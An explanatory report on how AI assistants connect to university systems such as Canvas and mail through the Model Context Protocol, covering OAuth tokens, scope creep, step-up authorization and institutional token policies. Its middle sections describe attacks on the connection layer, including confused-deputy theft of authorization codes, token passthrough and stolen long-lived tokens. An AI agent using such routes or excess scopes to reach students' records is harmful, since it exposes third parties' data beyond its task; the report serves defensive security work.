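# Permissions for AI connectors to institutional systems that hold personal data

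## How an assistant is connected to a university's systems

An AI connector is software that lets an AI assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, read from or act in another system. In a university, that system might be a learning platform, a mailbox, or the content management system behind the website. Through a connector, the assistant can look up who has handed in an essay, search a lecturer's mail or change a published page, rather than relying only on its training and what the user types or uploads. These systems hold personal data, much of it about people other than the staff member who set up the connection. The connection's permissions determine how much of that data the assistant can read or change.

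Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets assistants find and call other systems' tools. Anthropic, which makes Claude, released it in November 2024. The US National Security Agency's security guide *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes the protocol as the de facto standard for communication among AI-driven services. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main developer kits in July 2026, but automated builds inflate such counts, so they don't show how many users the protocol has.

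### The parts of a connection

Suppose a lecturer teaches a course of 180 students. On the morning after an essay deadline, the lecturer asks an assistant to find the students who haven't handed in the essay and email them a reminder. There are 23 of them. The assistant has one connector to Canvas, the university's learning platform, which is made by Instructure, and another to the lecturer's university mailbox.

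The lecturer's assistant consists of an application and a language model, and the model usually runs on the provider's computers. The model only produces text, so it cannot open Canvas itself. It can write a request for a *tool*, which is a single operation such as "list submissions" or "send message", and the application then has the request carried out. A model that chooses and makes a series of these requests towards a goal is an *agent*.

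The application contains an *MCP client*, which passes the request to an *MCP server*. The server is a program that offers a set of tools and turns each tool call into a query that the connected system accepts. Canvas returns data to the server, which passes it to the client. The application then adds the data to the model's *context*, the text the model uses to write its next step.

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) specifies that each client connects to exactly one server and that the full conversation stays with the application. A server should receive only the context it needs and should not see into other servers, so the Canvas server has no view of the mailbox. But this isolation doesn't stop the model from copying a name or a grade from a Canvas result into an email, because the results from both servers enter the same conversation.

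Canvas also has to accept the request as coming from someone with rights there. *OAuth* is the standard that lets an account holder give software access to a system without giving it a password. The lecturer signs in and approves the connection, and the connector receives an *access token*, a credential that it presents with each request. Stack Overflow's *Is that allowed?* compares an access token to a car key, since anyone who has it can use it until it expires or someone revokes it. A token may carry *scopes*, labels that limit the operations it allows. For example, a token may allow the connector to read mail but not send it.

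### One tool call, from request to result

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes the messages between client and server. For the first half of the lecturer's task, the sequence is roughly as follows.

1. The client asks the server for its list of tools. The server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language, and the inputs it takes. It may leave out tools that the token's scopes do not cover.
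2. The application gives the model these descriptions along with the lecturer's request.
3. The model picks a tool for listing submissions and fills in the course and the assignment.
4. The application may show the lecturer the call and wait for approval. The specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call, but it does not require this.
5. The client sends the call to the server.
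6. The server queries Canvas with the lecturer's credential. Canvas checks what the lecturer's account may see and returns the records.
7. The server sends back a result, the application adds it to the conversation, and the model works out what to do next.

The message in step 5 is short. Here is the specification's sample call, adapted to the example with invented names for the inputs:

```json
{
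  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "list_submissions",
    "arguments": {
      "course": "HIST-210",
      "assignment": "Essay 2"
    }
  }
}
```

The call does not include the lecturer's purpose. The server receives a request to list submissions for one essay, and that request would be the same if the lecturer were looking for weak students or checking one student's habits. Since the July 2026 revision of MCP, every request is also self-contained, with no opening handshake or session, so the client must send a token with every call to a remote server that requires one.

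The server's developer decides how much data each tool returns. The lecturer needs 23 names, but a tool that returns the whole submission list puts the records of all 180 students into the model's context, along with any other data in each row, and the model must filter them. The model then writes the reminder and calls a second tool, on the mailbox server, with the addresses and the text as inputs.

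### Where the data sits afterwards

The list stays in the conversation after the model has used it, and applications generally send the conversation back to the model with each new message. If the lecturer asks an unrelated question in the same chat an hour later, the application may well send the names of the missing students again.

The provider's own records are harder for a lecturer to see. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026) describes app results in ChatGPT as transient and says that OpenAI does not copy them into long-term storage or a search index. It also says that the workspace's retention settings for chats apply to these results, and that a compliance log for business customers records both the request to an app and the items returned. OpenAI keeps these log files for 30 days, and the customer can download them and keep them longer. "Transient" therefore seems to mean that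 OpenAI builds no separate copy of the source system. Students' names can still remain in the chat or the log after the answer appears. Sync apps, a separate type that OpenAI also offers, build an index in advance and refresh it every hour.

Anthropic logs the parameters and responses of tool calls. It does not train models on data from its Team and Enterprise plans, and on consumer plans it trains only on the data of users who have opted in. A lecturer who connects Canvas to a personal subscription may therefore work under different terms from a colleague in the university's workspace, even when both use data about the same students.

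Other copies are outside the provider's control. Canvas may keep a record of the requests it received. The 23 messages remain in the mailbox's sent folder, and the 23 students have copies too. If an outside company runs the MCP server, that company receives the inputs of each call and relays the results. OpenAI tells its customers to treat anything they send to a third party's server as external sharing, even if the workspace itself keeps data within one region.

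### Reading and writing

Listing submissions is a read, which leaves Canvas unchanged, while sending a reminder is a write because it creates or changes something. Administrators tend to grant reads more freely, which is partly reasonable because a mistaken write can alter a grade or delete a page. But in the lecturer's task, the read copies 180 students' records out of Canvas, and changing a setting later can't retrieve them.

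An assistant that reads incorrect data can also take incorrect actions based on it. Glama's directory page *Canvas MCP Server* includes release notes for an open-source server that connects assistants to Canvas. Version 1.13.0 fixed an error that had reported assignments in outside tools, such as the grading service Gradescope, as missing. A lecturer who sees such a list may notice that it looks wrong, but if an agent acts on it, students who met the deadline receive a reminder. Since that version, the server's messaging tool has always shown a preview before sending.

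OpenAI says that ChatGPT requires the user's confirmation before writing to an external system, but the administrator settings it lists include confirming every read and write, asking only before sensitive actions, and allowing broader use. In May 2026 Anthropic described most of its own connectors to Google, Microsoft and Slack as read-only. With a read-only mail connector, Claude could write the reminder in the chat, but the lecturer would have to send it. Anthropic also asks developers who list a connector in its directory to label each tool as read-only or destructive. Developers assign these labels themselves, and under the MCP specification, clients must not rely on them unless they trust the server.

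### Local and remote servers

A local MCP server runs on the lecturer's own computer. The application starts it as a background program, and the two exchange messages without a sign-in. The server still needs a credential for Canvas, which it reads from the computer's settings or password store. A remote server runs elsewhere, takes requests over the web and typically serves many users, so it needs a way to tell them apart. Most remote servers use OAuth for this, but the protocol does not require it, and the NSA warns that many implementations leave out authentication.

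Where the server runs determines who holds the credential. Anthropic keeps the token in its vault for remote connectors, while the token for a locally run extension stays on the user's device. Neither arrangement requires giving the model the token, and OpenAI says it keeps credentials out of prompts to make it harder for an attacker to extract them from the model.

A local server avoids one intermediary between Canvas and the assistant, which is useful. But its results still go to the model, so students' records leave the lecturer's machine unless the model runs there too.

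In May 2026 *Canvas MCP Server*, the open-source Canvas server's page on the public software index PyPI, advertised a hosted version that needed no installation. The page advised educators with student data under FERPA, the US law on education records, to install the software locally because the hosted version passed data through a third party's machine. The project has since shut down the hosted version. Its maintainers now say that a public server without an access gate is not safe to operate, partly because it would expose a tool that runs code.

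### Who put the connector there

Institutions choose some connectors themselves. Instructure sells an assistant that, according to Instructure's *IgniteAI Agent for Canvas*, can use more than 500 Canvas programming interfaces to act on a user's behalf, but only after an administrator has switched it on. Constellation Research's *Instructure launches IgniteAI Agent for Canvas, builds on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) reports that the assistant uses Claude and MCP through Amazon's model-hosting service, that regional hosting keeps student data in its region, and that institutions, departments and courses each have to opt in. A university that chooses a connector this way can question the supplier and switch the connector off.

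A lecturer can also connect Claude to Canvas without any administrator having to know. To install the open-source server in Claude's desktop application, the lecturer downloads a file, double-clicks it, and pastes in the address of the university's Canvas and a token created in their own account settings. The server has up to 128 tools, though its default setup registers fewer. They include `list_submissions` and `send_conversation`, which sends messages inside Canvas and has the sample prompt "Message students who haven't submitted". That prompt matches half of the lecturer's task almost word for word. Some universities partly restrict this kind of access. The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign makes staff and students request a Canvas token through a form, and tokens issued since August 2026 expire after 30 days.

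The university's own workspace with an AI provider falls between these two. An administrator enables a connector there for some or all staff, and each person then signs in to their own account. OpenAI also lets an institution claim its email domain, which stops ChatGPT from linking the institution's accounts to personal subscriptions. This control does not affect a different assistant that uses a local server and a pasted token.

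### What the task needs and what the account can reach

However the connector was added, it usually starts with the lecturer's own rights. Anthropic tells users in its guidance that their permissions on the external service determine what Claude can access. Lecturers have broad rights because their job is broad, but the reminder requires very few of them.

| | What the reminder needs | What the lecturer's account can typically reach |
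|---|---|---|
| Learning platform | The class list for one course; the essay's due date, with any extensions; who has submitted | Every course the lecturer teaches; the text of submissions; grades and comments; discussion posts; the power to change grades, post announcements and edit or delete course material |
| Mailbox | The addresses of 23 students; the power to send them one message | All mail received and sent, including students' messages about illness or complaints and colleagues' confidential mail; the power to write to anyone in the lecturer's name |

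*Least privilege* is the rule that a program should hold only the access its present task needs. A connector with the lecturer's full rights has far more access than this job needs. The excess matters mainly because it puts other people's records at risk, whereas the lecturer may take risks with their own. Almost everyone in the right-hand column is an *affected third party*, a person whose data the connector reads or changes but who did not set it up. The 23 late students get a useful reminder, but the other 157 handed in their essays on time, and their records also go to the model unless the tool filters the list before returning it.

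## How a connector gets its token and scopes

A connector can do only what its token, its scopes and the lecturer's own account allow. The server's developer defines the scopes, the assistant asks for some of them, and the lecturer or the university approves the request.

The rules come from the MCP revision of 28 July 2026, which is still current. *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) gives 30 March 2027 as the target date for the next revision. Support for a new revision arrives in stages, as Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) describes for Claude, so an assistant and the server it connects to may not yet follow the same one.

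### From a refused request to a token

Suppose the university runs a remote MCP server for Canvas, and the lecturer has just added it to the assistant. The assistant's MCP client has to get a token from an *authorization server*, which signs the lecturer in and issues tokens. The authorization server may be run by the MCP server's operator, or it may be a separate service, such as the university's login system. The messages below follow the samples in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization*, with invented addresses and scope names.

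The client first sends a request without a token. The MCP server refuses it with the status code 401:

```http
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer resource_metadata="https://canvas-mcp.example.edu/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource",
                         scope="submissions:read"
```

The reply gives the address of a document that describes the server, along with the scope that the request needs. The specification recommends this scope hint but does not require it. The client then fetches the document:

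```json
{
  "resource": "https://canvas-mcp.example.edu",
  "authorization_servers": ["https://login.example.edu"],
  "scopes_supported": [
    "submissions:read", "roster:read", "grades:read",
    "grades:write", "messages:send"
  ]
}
```

Once the client knows which authorization server to use, it fetches that server's description, which lists the addresses for signing in and getting tokens. It also records the server's identifier (the *issuer*) for a later check.

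The client also needs an ID so that the authorization server can tell which software is making the request. Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* sets an order of preference. If the client already has a registered ID, it should use that. Otherwise it should use a *client ID metadata document*, where the ID is a web address that the assistant's maker controls. The authorization server fetches a short file from that address, containing the client's name and the addresses to which the server may send users back. The fallback is dynamic registration, in which a client registers itself automatically. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists dynamic registration as deprecated, though it remains available for older authorization servers.

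A university has the most control with IDs registered in advance, because an administrator can decide which assistants get one. It can also keep a list of trusted domains and reject metadata documents from any other domain.

With its ID settled, the client opens the lecturer's browser at the authorization server. The request has these main parts:

```text
response_type=code
client_id=https://assistant.example.com/client.json
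redirect_uri=http://127.0.0.1:3000/callback
scope=submissions:read
resource=https://canvas-mcp.example.edu
code_challenge=E9Melhoa2Owv...
code_challenge_method=S256
```

The lecturer signs in, sees a page with the assistant's name on it, and approves. That name comes from the client's own metadata document, so the authorization server must also show the host name of the return address. Here the return address is the lecturer's computer, which is common for desktop applications. According to Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*, the metadata document proves who controls a web domain, but not which program on the computer is listening for the reply. A malicious program on that computer could therefore use the assistant's name.

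After the approval, the browser carries a one-time code back to the client, which exchanges it for an access token. The `code_challenge` in the authorization request is a hash of a secret that the client generated for this exchange. The client must send the secret with the code to get the token, so someone who steals only the code can't use it.

The July revision added a check to stop a hostile authorization server from obtaining a code issued by an honest one. If the response names an issuer, the client must compare it with the issuer it recorded earlier. The check gives no protection when an honest server omits its issuer name, which the specification still allows. The maintainers expect to require the name in a future revision.

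The `resource` line ties the token to one MCP server. The client must include it when asking for approval and again when collecting the token, and an MCP server must reject any token that the authorization server did not issue for it. A token for the Canvas server should therefore fail at the mailbox server, and the lecturer has to approve the mailbox separately. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* says the binding works only if the authorization server supports it. The client must send the `resource` line even without that support.

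The authorization server may also issue a *refresh token*, which lets the client get new access tokens without involving the lecturer. According to a Model Context Protocol proposal on refresh tokens, clients describe their own abilities when they register, so a malicious client could claim to support refresh tokens and so get long-lived access.

### The request for more

The assistant can now list the submissions. To write the reminder it also needs the addresses of the 23 students, and `submissions:read` does not cover the class list. The server replies with the status code 403:

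```http
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
                         scope="roster:read",
                         resource_metadata="https://canvas-mcp.example.edu/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource",
                         error_description="Class list permission required"
```

This reply starts *step-up authorization*, in which the client asks for a new token with more scopes, normally through the lecturer's browser, and then retries the failed call. The client should stop after a few attempts.

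Step-up authorization deals only with what a token may do. The identity company WorkOS points out that it does not establish how recently or how strongly a person proved they were present. A separate OAuth standard covers this, but MCP's authorization specification does not include that standard.

### Where access widens

An MCP server does not have to use any of this, because authorization is optional in the Model Context Protocol specification. A web-based server that does use authorization *should* follow the specification's rules, which is weaker than *must*. The authorization server, if there is one, must follow OAuth 2.1. SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026) reported that the July revision "mandates OAuth 2.1", but that is true only of the authorization server.

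Under the specification, local servers that communicate directly with the assistant should not use this exchange. A lecturer who pastes a Canvas token into a local server therefore never sees an approval page listing scopes, and the server never sends a 403 to request more. The token has whatever permissions Canvas originally gave it. This arrangement is common. According to the maintainers' roadmap, last updated in November (Model Context Protocol, 2026), existing servers rely on pasted keys and long-lived refresh tokens.

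Access also widens when the server omits the scope hint from its 401 reply. The client should then request every scope in `scopes_supported`. For the university's server, that means requesting five scopes, including one that allows changing grades, even though the lecturer only wanted a list of missing essays. If the server doesn't publish that list either, the client leaves the scope out of its request, and the authorization server determines which scopes to grant. The November 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol (2025) specification already included this fallback, so it was not new in July.

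Step-up authorization then adds to the scopes the client already has. When a 403 arrives, the client should request the newly required scopes together with those it requested before. Soormally's *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization* describes a test at the software company WunderGraph in which an official example client didn't do this. The client held `employees:read` and called a tool that needed `employees:write`. It requested only the new scope, so the new token lacked the old one. The next read failed, the client requested `employees:read` alone, and the browser kept opening in an endless loop.

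Under earlier guidance, servers were supposed to repeat the scopes a client already held. Soormally argued that a server should name only the scopes the current operation needs and that the client should keep track of the rest, which is how the July revision divides the work.

Under these rules, the lecturer's token gains scopes over a week. On Friday, the lecturer asks the assistant to enter a mark for a late essay.

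| Request | Server's reply | Scopes the client then asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Monday: list submissions for Essay 2 | 401, needs `submissions:read` | `submissions:read` |
| Monday: look up the addresses of 23 students | 403, needs `roster:read` | `submissions:read roster:read` |
| Friday: enter one mark | 403, needs `grades:write` | `submissions:read roster:read grades:write` |

The lecturer had a good reason to approve each step. But when the next deadline passes, the assistant prepares another reminder using a token that can also change grades, even though the reminder needs only the scopes from Monday. Anyone who steals the token gets every scope the lecturer approved, and a model that picks the wrong tool can use them too.

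The specification describes no step for a client to give up a scope once the task is over. An authorization server may grant fewer scopes than the client asked for, but the client builds its next request from the scopes it previously *requested*. Even if the lecturer had been able to decline `grades:write` on Friday, the client could ask for it again at the next step-up.

Adding scopes in steps is still better than the fallback. The token could have changed grades from Monday morning without the hint. Instead, it could not do so until Friday, and the lecturer saw a separate request for that permission.

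### The advice on minimal scopes

The protocol's security advice is stricter than its fallback. It recommends that a client start with a small set of low-risk scopes for finding tools and reading data, and that a server request more only when someone first attempts an operation that needs them. It also recommends that servers log each increase. The common mistakes it lists include publishing every possible scope in `scopes_supported`, using catch-all scopes such as `full-access`, and bundling unrelated permissions to avoid later prompts.

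The advice illustrates the danger with an attacker who obtains a token with broad scopes. The token is broad because the server listed every scope it had and the client requested them all. Yet the fallback instructs clients to request every listed scope whenever the hint is missing.

The stated reason for the fallback is that MCP clients are general-purpose programs and usually lack the information to choose among a particular system's scopes. They therefore request all of them and leave the decision to the authorization server and the user. This is fair for the client, since an assistant that connects to thousands of servers can't be expected to have details of what `roster:read` opens at one university. But the lecturer may not know either, and sees the list while trying to send a reminder. According to the same advice, some users will abandon a request with too many scopes; others will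 presumably approve it.

In the specification, `scopes_supported` is meant to list only the minimum scopes for basic use, and the fallback does little harm when the list is that short. But a server's developer may reasonably assume from the name that the field should list every scope the server supports. Putting a precise scope in every 401 reply is safer, because the client then never uses the fallback.

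The guidance for 403 replies is looser. A server may list only the scopes needed for the current operation, but the approach labelled "recommended" adds related scopes that are often used together, to reduce the number of prompts the user sees. Another option also adds scopes the client is likely to need soon. If the Canvas server grouped reading and writing grades, a lecturer who only wanted to see a mark would also give the connector permission to change it.

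Step-up authorization doesn't work everywhere, which gives developers another reason to ask for everything at the start. A user of the code editor Cursor reported, in *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope*, that the editor showed the error but offered no way to approve more scopes without signing out. On OpenAI's developer forum, the post *Mixed Auth & Scope Escalation Dissonance with MCP Spec* describes a mismatch between the 403 procedure and OpenAI's instructions for app developers. These are individual reports, and the companies may have changed their products since.

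### Confused deputies and forwarded tokens

A *confused deputy* is a program with legitimate authority that an attacker uses for their own ends. An MCP server can become one if it connects many assistants to one system.

Suppose the university registered its MCP server with Canvas under a single fixed ID. The lecturer approves the connection, and the Canvas sign-in page stores a cookie in the browser so that the lecturer does not have to approve it again. Later, an attacker registers a client with the MCP server, gives a return address they control, and sends the lecturer a link. When the lecturer clicks it, the sign-in page finds the cookie for the MCP server and skips the approval. The MCP server then sends a code to the attacker's address. The attacker exchanges the code for a token and can use the server's tools as the lecturer.

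The lecturer approved the MCP server's access to Canvas but never approved the attacker's client. The July revision therefore requires a server of this kind to get the user's consent for each dynamically registered client before it sends the user on to the system behind it. The server's consent page must name the client, list the scopes and show the return address. The server must also keep a record of the clients each user has approved, and accept a return address only if it matches the registered one exactly. Dynamic registration is one of the conditions for the attack, so its deprecation should eventually help, but MCP's policy keeps a deprecated feature for at least twelve months.

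Another fault, *token passthrough*, occurs when an MCP server accepts a token without checking that it was issued for that server, then forwards the same token to the connected system. A token stolen from another service might then work at the MCP server. The connected system's records may also show the wrong program as the source of the request, which makes an incident harder to investigate.

The specification forbids the Canvas server from forwarding the client's token to Canvas. The server must reject tokens not meant for it and use a separate token, issued by Canvas, for its own queries. The ban does not affect a local server that reads a pasted Canvas token from the lecturer's computer, because the client never sends that token.

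A narrow scope on one of the two tokens may restrict access less than it appears to. The assistant's token might allow only `submissions:read` while the MCP server's Canvas token has all the lecturer's rights. The MCP server's code then has to enforce the limit on every call. If a developer forgets the check on one tool, Canvas will accept a request from that tool even if it exceeds the assistant's scope. The protocol's advice lists relying on a token's scopes without such server-side checks as a mistake.

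### The NSA's criticisms and the July revision

The NSA published its guide in May 2026 and cited the November 2025 revision, so some of its criticisms might have been out of date by the end of July. Three of its criticisms concern access, and others concern logging.

The guide objects that MCP has no way to exchange role-based permissions when a connection starts, such as permissions that let a teaching assistant read submissions but not change grades. This criticism still holds for the core protocol. Under the July revision, each request includes the protocol version and the client's technical capabilities but has no field for the user's role. Scopes can provide some of this control, since a server can refuse to change a grade unless the token includes `grades:write`. But every developer defines their own scopes, and there is no standard way to tell a client that the lecturer leads one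 course and only observes another.

The NSA found that some implementations don't let users turn an approval into a lasting rule, and that a server users already trust can often change what it does without a new approval. The July revision does little about this. A tool triggers a new request when it needs a new scope, but not when it does more under an existing one. If the university's developer changed the submissions tool to also return notes about students' disability arrangements, the lecturer's existing `submissions:read` token would cover them. A server can notify clients that its list of tools has changed, but only clients that signed up receive the notice, and they don't have to show it to anyone. The protocol's advice describes silent changes to the meaning of a scope as a common mistake but contains no mechanism to stop them.

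The NSA's guide is only partly right about token lifetimes. It describes MCP as relying on access tokens without rules for refreshing, revoking or reusing them, and as recommending expiry and rotation without requiring either. The July revision of the specification does only recommend short-lived access tokens, and it sets no maximum lifetime. But for clients that cannot keep a secret, such as many desktop applications, authorization servers *must* replace the refresh token each time the client uses it. A stolen copy then stops working sooner, or its use reveals the theft. The list of changes since November 2025 does not mention this rule, so it was probably already in force when the NSA wrote its guide. The rule applies only where a server uses authorization.

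Anyone who holds an access token can currently use it. The maintainers plan to adopt a standard called DPoP, which requires a client to also prove that it holds a private key matching the token. A thief would then need both the token and the key.

### When the university decides instead of the lecturer

In the ordinary exchange, each user makes the decision, and the university may never learn of it. Staff sign in to their work accounts through a service called the organisation's *identity provider*. According to the draft standard from the IETF, the body that develops internet standards, this service does not see one application getting access to another through OAuth.

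Enterprise-managed authorization is an optional MCP extension that moves the decision to that service. *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (Carleton, 2026) announced in June that the extension was stable. Carleton argues that under the ordinary model, each employee has to approve every server separately, security staff cannot apply one policy, and people can connect a personal account to a work tool by mistake.

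Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* describes the procedure. In the running example it would go as follows.

1. The lecturer signs in to the assistant with their university account, and the client keeps the proof of that sign-in.
2. The client asks the identity provider for permission to reach the Canvas server.
3. The identity provider checks the university's policy, which can depend on the lecturer's group, role and circumstances such as the device they are using.
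4. If the policy allows it, the identity provider issues a signed grant. If not, the client gets nothing that it could exchange for a token.
5. The client presents the grant to the MCP server's authorization server and receives an ordinary access token.

The lecturer sees no approval page for the Canvas server. The grant itself is a short statement. This version adapts the sample in Model Context Protocol's *Identity assertion*, a guide for developers who use the official Python kit, and leaves out its serial number and issue time:

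```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.edu",
  "sub": "lecturer@example.edu",
  "aud": "https://auth.canvas-mcp.example.edu/",
  "client_id": "university-assistant",
  "resource": "https://canvas-mcp.example.edu/mcp",
  "scope": "submissions:read roster:read",
  "exp": 1796500300
}
```

The grant identifies the lecturer, the assistant, the one server the assistant may reach, the permitted scopes and its own expiry time. In the guide's sample, the grant lasts five minutes and can be used only once.

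This arrangement can stop a token from gaining scopes as in the table above. If the lecturer's assistant received a 403 for `grades:write` on Friday, it would ask the identity provider for a new grant with all three scopes. The authorization server in the guide issues only the scopes in the grant, whatever the client requests, so the university would have to add `grades:write` to its policy before any lecturer's assistant could use it. But the guide also allows an authorization server to work out scopes from the user's groups, and such a server could issue more scopes.

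The university can also withdraw access centrally. The extension's documentation describes revocation as immediate for all clients, but an access token the client already holds may well keep working until it expires. In the guide's sample, the token expires within five minutes. The sample server issues no refresh token, so the client must then return to the identity provider, which can refuse the request.

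The university decides how narrow a central policy is. Administrators will probably write rules for roles such as "teaching staff", who do need to change grades at some point. Giving every lecturer's assistant `grades:write` from the first login would recreate the fallback's problem across the whole institution, without an approval page where a cautious lecturer might notice it. Students never saw that page, so removing it makes little difference to them.

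A university may also have to wait some time before it can use the extension for the lecturer's task. The extension is never on by default, and the assistant, the identity provider and the MCP server's authorization server all have to support it. In June, Carleton named Okta as the first supported identity provider, and Anthropic's Claude products and Microsoft's Visual Studio Code as clients. The listed servers were mostly for office and design work, such as Asana, Atlassian, Canva and Figma, and none was a learning platform. The extension also has no effect when a lecturer installs a local server and pastes in a Canvas token.

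Both the ordinary exchange and the enterprise version start with a person signing in. That suits a lecturer who asks for a reminder and waits for the result, but not an agent that checks for missing essays every night while the lecturer is asleep. *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) acknowledges that authorization in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) "assumes a person with a browser at consent time", and makes agent identity one of the priorities for the coming releases. The MCP maintainers want agents to be able to sign in under their own identity or one that a user has delegated to them, and they argue that an agent should give any helper agents it starts less authority than it has itself. These plans have no firm date. Until they are in place, a nightly agent has to run on a stored key or a refresh token, with whatever scopes the lecturer last approved.

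## What a token opens in a learning platform

Canvas accepts two main kinds of credential from outside software. A lecturer can create a *personal access token* in their account settings and paste it into a program. An administrator can create a *developer key*, which registers the program with Canvas so that it can ask each user for a token through OAuth. A personal token usually carries all of its owner's rights, while an administrator can limit a developer key to specific operations.

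### Personal tokens and developer keys

The University of Minnesota (2025) warned its instructors that sharing a Canvas token is like giving away their username, password and the device that approves their sign-ins. An instructor there may have access to dozens of courses, and the token opens all of them.

A developer key can be much narrower. According to Instructure's *Developer Keys*, every operation in the Canvas API, the interface through which other programs use Canvas, has its own scope. For the lecturer's reminder, a key might need only three:

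```text
url:GET|/api/v1/courses/:course_id/assignments
url:GET|/api/v1/courses/:course_id/assignments/:assignment_id/submissions
url:GET|/api/v1/courses/:course_id/users
```

`GET` means that a scope allows reading. The first scope lets the connector list a course's assignments and deadlines, the second lets it list the submissions for one assignment, and the third lets it list the people in the course. If the connector tried to change a grade, Canvas would reject the request because the key has no scope for that operation.

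Even these three scopes give access to more than the lecturer needs. `:course_id` is a placeholder, so each scope works in every course the lecturer can see, not just HIST-210. A submission record includes the grade, so a connector that can check for missing essays can also read the marks on submitted ones.

Canvas also lets a program request related records through an `include` parameter, so a request for a course's assignments can also return the students' submissions. With a scoped token, this works only if the administrator has turned on a separate option. Leaving that option off is safer, because when it is on, a scope that appears to cover deadlines also covers students' work.

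Some developer keys have no scopes, so their tokens can reach everything the user can. New keys now enforce scopes by default, according to Instructure's *How do I enable scoping for a developer API key in an account?*. In an early 2025 version of the same guide, scopes were off by default, so a university may still have older keys without limits. An administrator can also remove the limits from an existing key, and tokens that users have already approved then keep working and can reach everything those users can.

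Canvas limits the length of the request in which a program lists its scopes, so each request has room for about 110 of them. A connector that used 500 operations would need about five tokens, which gives developers a practical reason to prefer an unscoped key.

Only an administrator of the university's main Canvas account, or an Instructure employee, can set a key's scopes. A lecturer therefore needs an administrator's help to get the narrow credential, and otherwise gets the broad one. Instructure's policy, quoted in *How do I manage API access tokens in my user account?*, forbids users from creating a token to insert into an application. On a plain reading, that covers a lecturer who pastes a token into a local MCP server.

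A university could use two Canvas features to give the lecturer a narrow token without registering a new application. According to Instructure's *Access Tokens*, a personal token can have scopes too, but Canvas ignores them unless the university has enabled scopes on the default developer key. An administrator can also create a token for someone else, who must activate it before it works.

### Missouri's case against personal tokens

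The University of Missouri System has stopped letting users create their own Canvas tokens. Its *UM Information Security justification for disabling Canvas API Tokens* describes a token as "functionally equivalent to a permanent password that ignores MFA". MFA, or multi-factor authentication, is the extra check at sign-in, such as a code on a phone. Canvas doesn't repeat that check when a program presents a token, so a stolen token works from anywhere. Tokens are no longer permanent, because Instructure has since set a maximum lifetime.

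The team also objects that users can't restrict a token to reading, to one course or to one task. This is partly up to the university, which can allow Canvas to attach scopes to personal tokens. But even a scoped token works across all of the user's courses.

Missouri's third objection is to the AI tools and browser extensions that request tokens. According to the team, many run on outside companies' computers, store tokens insecurely and have unclear data retention rules. The university has no contract with these companies. The team gives no figures for how often this has caused harm. Even if no data leaks, the lack of a contract is a problem because the university can't require the company to delete 180 students' data.

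The team adds that a token's actions are hard to tell apart from its owner's in Canvas logs. A later page, the University of Missouri System's *Canvas user API token policy*, warns that a badly written agent could send enough requests to slow Canvas for everyone. This concern seems weaker, since the open-source Canvas server's documentation gives a limit of about 700 requests every ten minutes.

Missouri has approved ChatGPT's education and enterprise versions, Google Gemini, NotebookLM and Copilot for use with student records. It also allows API access through reviewed tools and centrally managed tokens, and in rare cases approves a token for a member of staff. But it objects to a lecturer giving full account access to a company that nobody at the university has checked.

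### How the rules tightened

Instructure began to limit personal tokens in autumn 2025, mainly because of how students were using them. AlexisNast, an Instructure employee, reported in the post *Strengthening Security in Canvas* (2025) that more students were setting up AI tools to complete assignments for them.

The first change, recorded in Instructure's *Canvas Deploy Notes (2025-09-10)* (2025), added a setting that let administrators stop students from creating tokens. A second setting extended the block to everyone except administrators. In October, Instructure required a stated purpose for each new token and let administrators see and delete tokens from a user's profile. It also limited tokens, including existing ones, to 120 days for users with only student roles. Teachers, teaching assistants and course designers could still create tokens that never expired, according to Instructure's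 *Canvas Deploy Notes (2025-10-08)* (2025).

Instructure's *Canvas Deploy Notes (2025-11-05)* (2025) extended the block on students to observers, a role that parents often hold. It also confirmed that anyone with both student and instructor roles was exempt from the 120-day limit. A doctoral student who took one course and taught another could therefore have a permanent token.

These limits made sense for preventing cheating but did little to protect other people's data, because a student's token mostly opens that student's own records. Lecturers' tokens open the records of whole classes, and Instructure set no time limit on these tokens.

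Before the May 2026 breach of Canvas, instructors' personal tokens at Ohio State University had no time limit. After the breach, the university switched off the creation of personal tokens that month. It had already planned to do this at the end of the spring semester, according to a notice to its Canvas users (Ohio State University, *CarmenCanvas*, 2026). Instructure then expired all existing personal tokens, according to a later notice (Ohio State University, *CarmenCanvas*). Instructors could create tokens again from 13 August, but for at most 90 days, a shorter limit than students had the year before. Instructure set that maximum, and the university can't change it.

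Instructure also changed how users approve outside tools (Instructure, 2026). Some institutions had been using a script to accept permissions on their users' behalf when a tool opened, so a lecturer there may never have seen the permissions accepted in their name. Since May, users have had to go through the approval page themselves.

Missouri tells its staff that Instructure will remove tokens altogether in the first half of 2027, and that it is unclear whether there will be an acceptable replacement. Instructure doesn't appear to have announced this publicly. The closest match in Releasebot's *Canvas LMS Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a collection of the company's notices, is a May 2026 item on removing personal tokens from Free for Teacher accounts. Missouri may have heard about the wider removal as a customer. If Missouri is right, local MCP servers that rely on a pasted token will stop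 working, and lecturers will need an administrator to set up another way to connect.

### What four universities allow

Universities can be stricter than Instructure. Ohio State lets instructors create their own tokens, but BYU-Idaho (*Canvas API Token Request Process*), the University of Florida (*API Tokens*) and Case Western Reserve University (*Canvas API Access Token Procedure*) require a request.

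| University | Lecturers | Students | Longest lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio State University | Create their own | None | 90 days |
| BYU-Idaho | On request, with permissions that fit the job | On request, read-only | Not stated |
| University of Florida | On request; teaching assistants also need the instructor's approval | None | 90 days, with a new request each time |
| Case Western Reserve University | On request, for a stated use tied to their work | With a faculty sponsor, normally for coursework | 90 days for staff, 30 for students |

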